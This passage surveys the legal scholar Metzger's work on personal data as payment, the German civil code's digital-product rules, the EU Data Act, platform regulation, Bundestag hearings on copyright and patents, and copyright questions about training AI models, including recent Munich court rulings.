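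Metzger discussed the new directive in a chapter on a market model for personal data in *Data as Counter-Performance* (2020), a book edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer that came out of a colloquium in Münster. Its title shows that scholars kept using the term "counter-performance" after the legislators had dropped it.

### Sections 327 to 327u and the courts

Germany had to fit the directive into its civil code, the BGB, which has separate rules for sales, leases, services and other types of contract. In a 2019 article, Metzger asked whether the BGB needed a new type of contract for digital content and services or only selective reform. The legislature added sections 327 to 327u, which apply to consumer contracts on digital products whether the contract otherwise resembles a sale, a lease or a service. They took effect on 1 January 2022. Metzger commented on them in the *Münchener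 Kommentar*, a standard multi-volume commentary on the BGB.

Section 327(3) extends the rules to consumers who provide personal data instead of paying a price. In the photo-storage example, the users can now require the company to repair a defective service. If it fails to, they can end the contract and may be able to claim damages. They cannot ask for a price reduction because they have paid no money. The code compensates for this by letting them end the contract even over a minor defect, which consumers who pay a price cannot do.

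Like the directive, section 327(3) does not call data a counter-performance. It protects users as if they had paid, but does not settle whether their contract is reciprocal in Metzger's sense. Scholars are still working on the question. Chandna-Hoppe's book on counter-performance (2026) examines personal data as consideration and the limits that mandatory law imposes.

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) used similar language in its *Urteil vom 27. März 2025* (2025). A consumer association had sued Meta over the information Facebook gave users before online games gained access to their data. In a headnote, the court describes internet business models that consumers "remunerate" by disclosing personal data. It concludes from this that the GDPR's duties to inform users are centrally important, because people decide at the same time whether to use a service and whether to consent. The case concerned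 unfair competition and data protection, so the headnote supports Metzger's description of the economic exchange more than his classification of the contract.

The Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) decided two cases on 18 December 2025 about a social network's processing of personal data. In the statement of facts in OLG München's *Endurteil v. 18.12.2025* (2025), the court describes the personalised advertising that users see as the counter-performance for free use of the network. The network processes users' data for this advertising. The court took this description from the lower court's summary of undisputed facts, so it is not a ruling on what users owe. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

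The other case, OLG München's *Unzulässige Bereitstellung eines Tools zur Off-Site-Datenverarbeitung* (2025), concerned a tool that collects data about people's activity outside the network. According to the editorial headnotes, users can ask a court to declare that their contract does not permit certain uses of data. The court also found that processing the collected data unfiltered violated the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. This principle limits how much data a company can take as payment, whereas a company is largely free to set a high price in money.

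## Advice on EU rules for platforms, data and AI training

Much of the law Metzger works on now comes from the EU, and he has commented on several of these laws in draft. He has also appeared as an expert before committees of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament.

### Two hearings in the Bundestag

On 3 December 2014 the Committee on the Digital Agenda discussed copyright reform and the press publishers' right. Germany had introduced this right in 2013 so that newspaper and magazine publishers could stop search engines and news aggregators from showing their articles without a licence. Publishers hoped that Google would pay for licences. The right did not cover single words or very short excerpts.

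In his written answers to the committee, *Öffentliches Fachgespräch zum Thema Urheberrecht*, Metzger (2014) recommended abolishing the special right for publishers at the next opportunity. At most, he would have replaced it with a rule that let search engines show short excerpts without permission but required them to pay. He thought such a rule did not need a special right for publishers, because the European Court of Justice already treated very short extracts as copies.

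A search engine unwilling to pay for a licence can leave the excerpts out, and the publisher then loses readers. Metzger's alternative removed the need for consent but did not oblige anyone to show the excerpts. He cited a new Spanish law as a step towards this alternative. Google closed its Spanish news service because of that law about two weeks after the hearing, so a duty to pay can fail much as a right to prohibit can.

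His answer on the press reflected his more general view that whenever rightholders gained a new means of enforcement, users moved on to something the law did not yet reach, as they had from file-sharing to streaming. He therefore preferred to permit such uses and charge for them, for example through a surcharge on broadband connections. Collecting societies would distribute the money, mainly to authors. Germany had done something similar in 1965, when it allowed private copying in return for a payment. Metzger conceded that supporters of such a "culture flat rate" rarely specified which uses it would permit and on what terms.

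Metzger also found the exceptions for education and research too narrow. According to a draft position paper by the German Physical Society on the same questions (DPG 2014), measures against illegal file-sharing were already hampering scientific exchange. Germany rewrote these exceptions in 2018, but with specific rules rather than the open clause Metzger favoured.

Legislators went against Metzger's advice on the press publishers' right. The European Court of Justice held in 2019 that the German right was inapplicable because Germany had not notified the Commission of the draft. In the same year the EU created its own press publishers' right, which Germany implemented in 2021. Metzger had also asked the EU to review the rules shielding platforms from liability for their users' infringements, and it did so for large upload platforms in Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. In 2021 he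 and Timm Pravemann published two articles on the German statute implementing Article 17, and called the draft a legislative tightrope walk.

At the second hearing, on 24 February 2021, the Health Committee considered a motion by the opposition party Die Linke on patent protection during the Covid-19 pandemic. In his statement, *Anhörung als Sachverständiger*, Metzger (2021) found the motion's concern understandable but doubted its remedies. German patent law already allowed compulsory licences, which let another manufacturer use a patent against the owner's will, and courts had recently dealt with several cases on medicines. But the patent owner must first have refused a licence on reasonable terms, and Metzger saw no sign of such refusals. He argued that the main bottleneck was a shortage of manufacturers able to make the vaccines, and that a licence would not give other manufacturers the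 necessary capacity or clinical data.

He also opposed the proposal by India and South Africa to suspend patent protection worldwide. It would have allowed large pharmaceutical companies, including Chinese and Russian ones, to use German start-ups' patents without permission. Supporters of the suspension could reply that few companies will build a vaccine plant if a patent owner can shut it down, so the absence of blocked manufacturers proves little. Metzger did not rule out compulsory licences if patents later blocked production. In June 2022, World Trade Organization members agreed on a much narrower measure, which made it easier for developing countries to authorise the production of patented Covid-19 vaccines.

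In December 2024 Metzger presented *Rechtliche Möglichkeiten zur Änderung des Patentschutzes von Pflanzen*, a legal opinion commissioned by the Greens in the Bundestag. The European Parliament wanted to exclude plants bred with new gene-editing methods from patents altogether. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *News*, Metzger examined whether such an exclusion was compatible with world trade law and the European Patent Convention, and proposed restricting the scope of plant patents instead. A month later he, Herbert Zech and Michael Kock published draft wording for an amendment to the EU's Biotechnology Directive.

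### Platforms and access to data

In December 2020 the European Commission proposed two regulations on online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals mainly with illegal content and the risks that very large platforms create for society. A platform must, for example, let people report illegal posts and explain its decision when it removes one. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", a small group of companies that control access to many customers. It imposes duties on them in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove an abuse of market power case by case.

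Metzger analysed both proposals in "Taming the Giants: The DSA/DMA Package" (2021) with Martin Eifert, Heike Schweitzer and Gerhard Wagner, all professors in Berlin. Eifert works on public law, Schweitzer worked on competition law and Wagner works on liability, all fields the package touches. The article appeared in the *Common Market Law Review* more than a year before the EU adopted the two acts.

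Metzger and Schweitzer also worked together on a study of data access and sharing in Germany and the EU, completed in 2022 for the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs. Their co-authors were Knut Blind, Heiko Richter, Crispin Niebel and Frederik Gutmann. The study is subtitled "a legal, economic and competition policy angle". In 2021 Metzger contributed to a volume published by the justice ministry and a Max Planck institute, with a chapter on contractual rights to obtain and transfer data.

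In 2022, Metzger and Simon Schrör published an article on how lawyers comment on legislation in professional journals, as Metzger does himself.

### The machine owner and the Data Act

Suppose a company owns a milling machine whose sensors record load, temperature and wear and send the readings to the manufacturer. The company wants an independent workshop to service the machine, and the workshop needs the readings to see which parts are wearing out. German law recognises no ownership of data comparable to ownership of the machine, so the manufacturer can withhold the readings as long as it controls the server and no contract requires it to share them.

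The Commission's draft Data Act of February 2022 was meant to change this. Metzger and Schweitzer examined it in two 2023 articles. One was "Shaping Markets: A Critical Evaluation of the Draft Data Act". In the other, they considered the new access rights alongside competition law and the DMA, and asked in the title whether these would open "the Data Treasures for Competition and Innovation".

Competition law and the DMA would rarely help the owner of the milling machine. Under competition law, the owner would normally have to show dependence on the manufacturer or that the manufacturer dominates a market, and such proceedings can take years. The DMA binds only gatekeepers, and a maker of milling machines is unlikely to be one. The draft Data Act gave every user of a connected product a right to the data, whatever the manufacturer's market power, and let the user have the data sent to a third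 party such as the workshop.

Under the draft, this right covered the readings but not conclusions the manufacturer had drawn from them, such as a forecast of when a part would fail. The workshop could not use the readings to develop a competing machine. A start-up that wanted to train fault-detection software on data from a thousand machines would have had to persuade their owners to request the data. The manufacturer needed the owner's agreement to use non-personal data for its own purposes, but it could put a clause granting it in the sales contract, and most owners would probably sign. Manufacturers could reply that they pay for the sensors and the analysis, and would invest less if rivals could use the results to copy their products.

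The EU adopted the Data Act in December 2023 and kept the basic structure. Metzger then wrote "Contracts under the Data Act: Review of standard terms and FRAND conditions" (2024) on two of the Act's controls over contracts, a fairness test for contract terms and "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) conditions. The chapter appeared in a volume edited by Andreas Sattler and Zech, which grew out of a workshop in June 2023. According to *Aktuelles*, Zech's news page at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, the volume's overall finding is that the Act conflicts with other areas of law in several places, and that it will largely be up to the European Court of Justice to reconcile them.

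Under Article 13 of the Act, an unfair term about data does not bind a business if another business imposed it unilaterally. The Commission's draft protected only small and medium-sized companies, but the final text protects companies of any size. A term is always unfair if, for example, it excludes liability for intentional harm or gross negligence. The Act presumes other terms to be unfair, such as one that prevents a company from using data it supplied. Courts have to assess whether any other term grossly deviates from good commercial practice and is contrary to good faith.

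German courts already review standard terms between businesses under the BGB, but the conditions under Article 13 are different. Under Article 13, a term counts as imposed only if the other party tried to negotiate it and could not influence it. A workshop that signs the manufacturer's form without objecting may therefore have no claim under Article 13, while the BGB requires no attempt to negotiate. Article 13 also covers a clause written for a single contract, whereas the BGB's rules on standard terms are aimed mainly at terms drafted for repeated use. Neither set of rules normally lets a court decide whether the price is fair.

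The FRAND requirement in Article 8 fills part of that gap. The owner can obtain the readings free of charge, but the manufacturer may ask the workshop for reasonable compensation, which can include a margin. If the workshop is a small or medium-sized business, the manufacturer can normally charge only the cost of making the data available. The manufacturer may not treat comparable recipients differently, and must show that it has not done so if a recipient makes a reasoned complaint.

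FRAND terms come from patent law, where owners of patents needed for a technical standard promise to license them on such terms. In patent cases, courts often compare the disputed royalty with those in existing licences. Few comparable contracts exist so far for machine data, and readings that are valuable to one workshop may be useless to another. The Act provides for compensation guidelines and dispute settlement bodies, which may matter more in practice than litigation over a single machine.

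The Act has applied since 12 September 2025, so the owner of the milling machine can now enforce the right that Metzger and Schweitzer discussed as a proposal. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have had to design new connected products so that users can access the data easily and, where technically feasible, directly. The fairness test covers contracts concluded after the Act began to apply, and will extend to certain older long-term contracts in September 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments in its "Digital Omnibus". One of them would give manufacturers more scope to refuse access if trade secrets could end up in countries with weak protection.

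### Training AI on other people's texts

Metzger has published much less on AI than on data, and his known contributions on AI concern copyright. A January 2026 copy of his publication list at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin contains no titles on AI, but its newest entries date from 2024, so it may omit later work. Zech, not Metzger, wrote an expert report on liability for autonomous digital systems for the German Jurists' Conference.

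Developers train a language model by copying large numbers of texts and adjusting the model until it predicts them well. In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the EU adopted the Copyright Directive, which contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. Article 3 is for scientific research, while Article 4 is open to everyone, including companies, unless rightholders opt out.

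In the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), 17 scholars call for urgent clarification of how these exceptions apply. Metzger signed the opinion but was not one of the six members who drafted it. A footnote records that some signatories disagree with EU law's broad definition of copying, so Metzger's signature is evidence that he supported the opinion overall, but not that he held every view in it.

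The Society considers that the exceptions can cover parts of the training process, but not later steps such as offering the model to customers or generating text with it. It therefore regards competition from AI-generated works as irrelevant to whether training falls under Article 4. Lost income from licensing texts as training data might be relevant.

The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. The Society wants the EU to clarify who may opt out, when, and by what technical means. It also wants to prevent companies from relying on the exception for research organisations to train commercial models. A research organisation may compile a list of links to images under Article 3 of the Copyright Directive, but a company that trains a commercial model on those images must still rely on Article 4 or obtain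 a licence. The Society also criticises the AI Act's definition of open-source models as too narrow because it excludes models that are monetised in any way.

Another concern is who gets paid. Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, observes a clear trend towards individual licences, which the opt-out encourages because it gives rightholders something to sell. The Society argues that if a publisher licenses its archive, the journalists should receive an appropriate share. It admits that each share may be tiny when a model learns from millions of texts, and suggests examining collective payments or contributions to cultural funds. In 2014, Metzger had recommended collective payment for other uses.

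### The panel on journalism

On 17 October 2025 Metzger opened and closed a panel on what copyright can contribute to journalism, held at the annual conference of GRUR, where he has held office. His slides, *Journalismus in der Krise* (Metzger 2025), started from falling circulation and the move of advertising to platforms. Copyright used to matter little to newspapers because being first with the news protected them well enough, but today anyone can copy a story within seconds.

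He found problems with other ways of paying for journalism. Tax money could make newspapers dependent on politicians. Broadcasting-style fees for private publishers might create problems that are hard to contain, and publishers who rely on targeted advertising adapt their content to it. Compared with these options, stronger copyright looked "less hopeless" to him than it did in isolation. He concluded that copyright can help journalism but will not save it alone. He rejected laissez-faire because he thought it too dangerous for democracy to let the market destroy journalism and wait for a replacement.

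This is a change of emphasis from 2014, when he warned against creating more exclusive rights. But he has not simply adopted the publishers' position. He also raised for discussion whether publishers should hold an exclusive right at all, or whether a collecting society should manage it to prevent further concentration and bias.

Metzger also asked, without answering, whether the EU should extend the reproduction right to copies made abroad if the resulting products are offered in the EU. At present, a developer that copies German newspaper articles on a server in California to train an AI model does not infringe German copyright by doing so, even if it later sells the model in Berlin. An extension would stop developers from avoiding EU law by training abroad. But it would also apply EU law to conduct that may be lawful where it takes place, the same difficulty the CLIP group faced with online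 infringements.

The other speakers on the panel gave reasons for caution. Linda Kuschel of the Bucerius Law School wrote in her slides that special treatment for journalism requires a definition that the programs collecting training data can also recognise. She added that AI also competes with other kinds of works, and that not every model competes with the texts used to train it. She distinguished training from systems that retrieve and summarise current articles, which may harm the press more directly.

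Kuschel also discussed a levy on the output of AI services. It would treat European and foreign providers alike without extending copyright to servers abroad, and providers would pay once they have revenue. However, the levy would be difficult to calculate and distribute fairly. Malte Stieper of the University of Halle argued that copyright cannot justify protecting information as such. Till Steinvorth, whose contribution dealt with competition law, saw market power as the problem, because publishers depend on Google and Meta but neither company depends on any single publisher.

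### Courts and EU reform in 2026

The Munich Regional Court I, which enforced the GPL in 2004, has since dealt with some of these questions in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. It found that a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it. According to an editorial headnote to the judgment (LG München I, 2025), the mining exception covers copies made to assemble training data but not copies made in training the model itself, which is narrower than the Society's reading. The judgment lists the Higher Regional Court in Munich as the court of appeal.

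Scholars disagree about the court's reasoning on copies inside the model. MMKH (2026), a set of lecture slides, cites one who finds it convincing at its core and another who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. The slides also raise the concern that the judgment amounts to a ban on language models, since nobody can license all the texts they need. VG Wort, the German collecting society for authors and publishers, notes a similar split over the mining exception and refers to *Like Company v Google*, a case before the European Court of Justice that raises the issue.

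On 31 July 2026 the Munich court went further in a case about a music generator, prohibiting the defendant from copying certain songs in the United States to train an AI model (LG München I 2026). The order comes close to Metzger's question of whether EU copyright itself should cover copies made abroad. It does not answer that question, because a German court with jurisdiction over copying in the United States would normally apply American law to it under the Rome II Regulation.

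Legislators are considering that too. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for an additional legal framework for generative AI, and by June the Commission was collecting evidence for an initiative that might include mediation and new measures on remuneration. In a submission, the umbrella organisation of European authors' societies (GESAC 2026) demands that EU copyright law apply to every AI service available in the EU, wherever training takes place, and cites in support a French advisory report of December 2025 on the applicable law. GESAC, which represents the people who would receive the payments, also wants courts to presume that a provider used protected works if it refuses to cooperate or disclose its sources. It opposes a central EU register of opt-outs, which it thinks would cause further delay.
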